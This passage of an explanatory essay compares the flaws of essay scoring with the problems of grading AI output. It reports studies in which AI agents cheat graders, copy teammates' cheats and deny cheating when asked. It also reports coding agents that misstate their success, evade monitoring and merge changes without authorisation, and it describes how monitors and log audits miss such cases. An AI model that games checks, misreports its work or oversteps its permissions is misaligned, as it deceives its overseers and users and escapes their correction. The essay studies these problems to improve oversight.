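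It's unclear from these rates how much of the cheating came from training against a flawed grader, but they suggest that modern training doesn't inevitably lead to high rates. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them.

Cheating can also spread without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which AI agents could read their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had passed the automated check, 94% of agents cheated. Agents were also given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". A testing programme that catches a memorised essay can expect other students to become more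 careful about using it, but Vaid's agents could learn the trick from the rejected example.

### No agreed score and nobody to complain

Human scores are an imperfect standard for essays, but experts can usually agree that a strong essay does not deserve a zero. For AI work that experts can't judge, there may be no standard. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling only because they had an answer key that they did not use in training. Without a key, a developer watching the reward rise would not know when to stop training.

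Nearly all the evidence on debate comes from questions where developers don't need it, because researchers need known answers to score the judges. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and puzzles for this reason, and they treat success on open-ended work, such as designing experiments, as an untested hypothesis.

With AI output, there is also no one to appeal a wrong grade. In Lowell, a teacher noticed a wrong zero, and in Texas, districts appeal when they expect a higher score. But when a grader wrongly marks down a good answer during a model's training, the model becomes less likely to give that answer again.

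Asking the model about its own work is not a dependable substitute for reviewing it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

People who use AI output do complain about faults they can see, such as code that crashes. But a user who believes an agent's false claim that the work is finished doesn't know there is a problem to report. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170.

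Developers can, however, create an AI critic to appeal grades. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates earned reward by contesting solutions that the judge might otherwise have accepted. In a longer version, the solver could answer the criticism, so it could also contest an unfair verdict. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster, but the extra round offset this. Unlike a parent in Texas, an AI critic can challenge every answer, though this takes more computing. How readily it looks for undeserved credit depends on its reward.

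### Rare and severe errors

The error in an essay score can't be larger than the range of the scale. A testing programme can therefore learn a lot from averages, even though they hide serious individual errors like the Lowell zero. In some other uses of AI, there is no such limit on the harm a single error can do.

Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks and makes 5,000 small mistakes that cost $10 each and one mistake that costs $10 million. The small mistakes cost $50,000 in total, so the large one accounts for 99.5% of the damage. A grader that catches every small mistake and misses the large one would agree almost perfectly with human experts. People reading tasks at random would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100,000.

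Serious misbehaviour by agents is sometimes much more common than that. In the coding study, about 2% of sessions involved severe attempts to evade monitoring, so a random sample of 150 sessions would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overstepping with deception. The list can't be used to estimate a rate, because METR collected known incidents instead of sampling ordinary use.

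Occasional errors are acceptable in benchmark averages and draft summaries, as they are in essay scoring. An agent that can change or delete things needs a different safeguard, such as a person's approval before risky steps. Some of the coding agents merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that the changes had passed review, so the system has to block risky steps until a person approves them, not just instruct the agent to wait.

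### Where AI output is easier to check

A student writes an exam essay once, but a developer can run a model on the same task many times. Gray Swan, for instance, runs each version of a scenario five times. Researchers can also change only one detail between runs, as Vaid did with the label on a teammate's cheat. A student who sat the same test twice would remember the first attempt. However, repetition exposes only errors that vary between runs. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from their judge on every solution, and the solver still learned to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes.

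An essay rater sees only the finished essay, but a developer can log every command an agent runs and every file it opens, then search those logs for behaviour that the final answer does not reveal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed on 41.5% of attempts but succeeded honestly on only 26.1%, so the pass rate alone would have greatly overstated the skill they had shown. The strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

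Logs are useful only if someone recognises the problem in them. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. His own figures imply cheated passes in about 15% of attempts made without a warning. The models differed, and the test conditions may have too, so better detection may explain only part of the gap. NIST (2025) used software to search old logs and had people confirm each case it reported. The human check removes false alarms, but as with other kinds of routing, people don't review the cases the software fails to flag. NIST cautions that its tool may have missed some cheating.

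To plant errors, testing programmes have to find or commission essays with known faults, whereas a language model can generate flawed examples. Liu and colleagues used one to make 64 manipulated debates from four detective stories. They inserted each kind of rhetoric on the guilty side and on the innocent side, in two versions, and left the opponent's words unchanged. A developer can use the same method to test reviewers, and can make new examples when reviewers get used to the old ones. As with feedback drafts, the planted faults need to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

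A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program can then check every step. Jargon and padding don't affect the result, and the reviewer doesn't need to understand the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem or software property. This takes much less reading, but a mistake here can make a valid proof useless, much as a faulty test can pass bad code.

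Even a perfect check on each answer during training does not guarantee good answers to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, the gap between the solver's results on training problems and on new ones was larger than with the AI judge. Legal memos and medical advice have no proof checker, so developers still need rubrics and people who can apply them.
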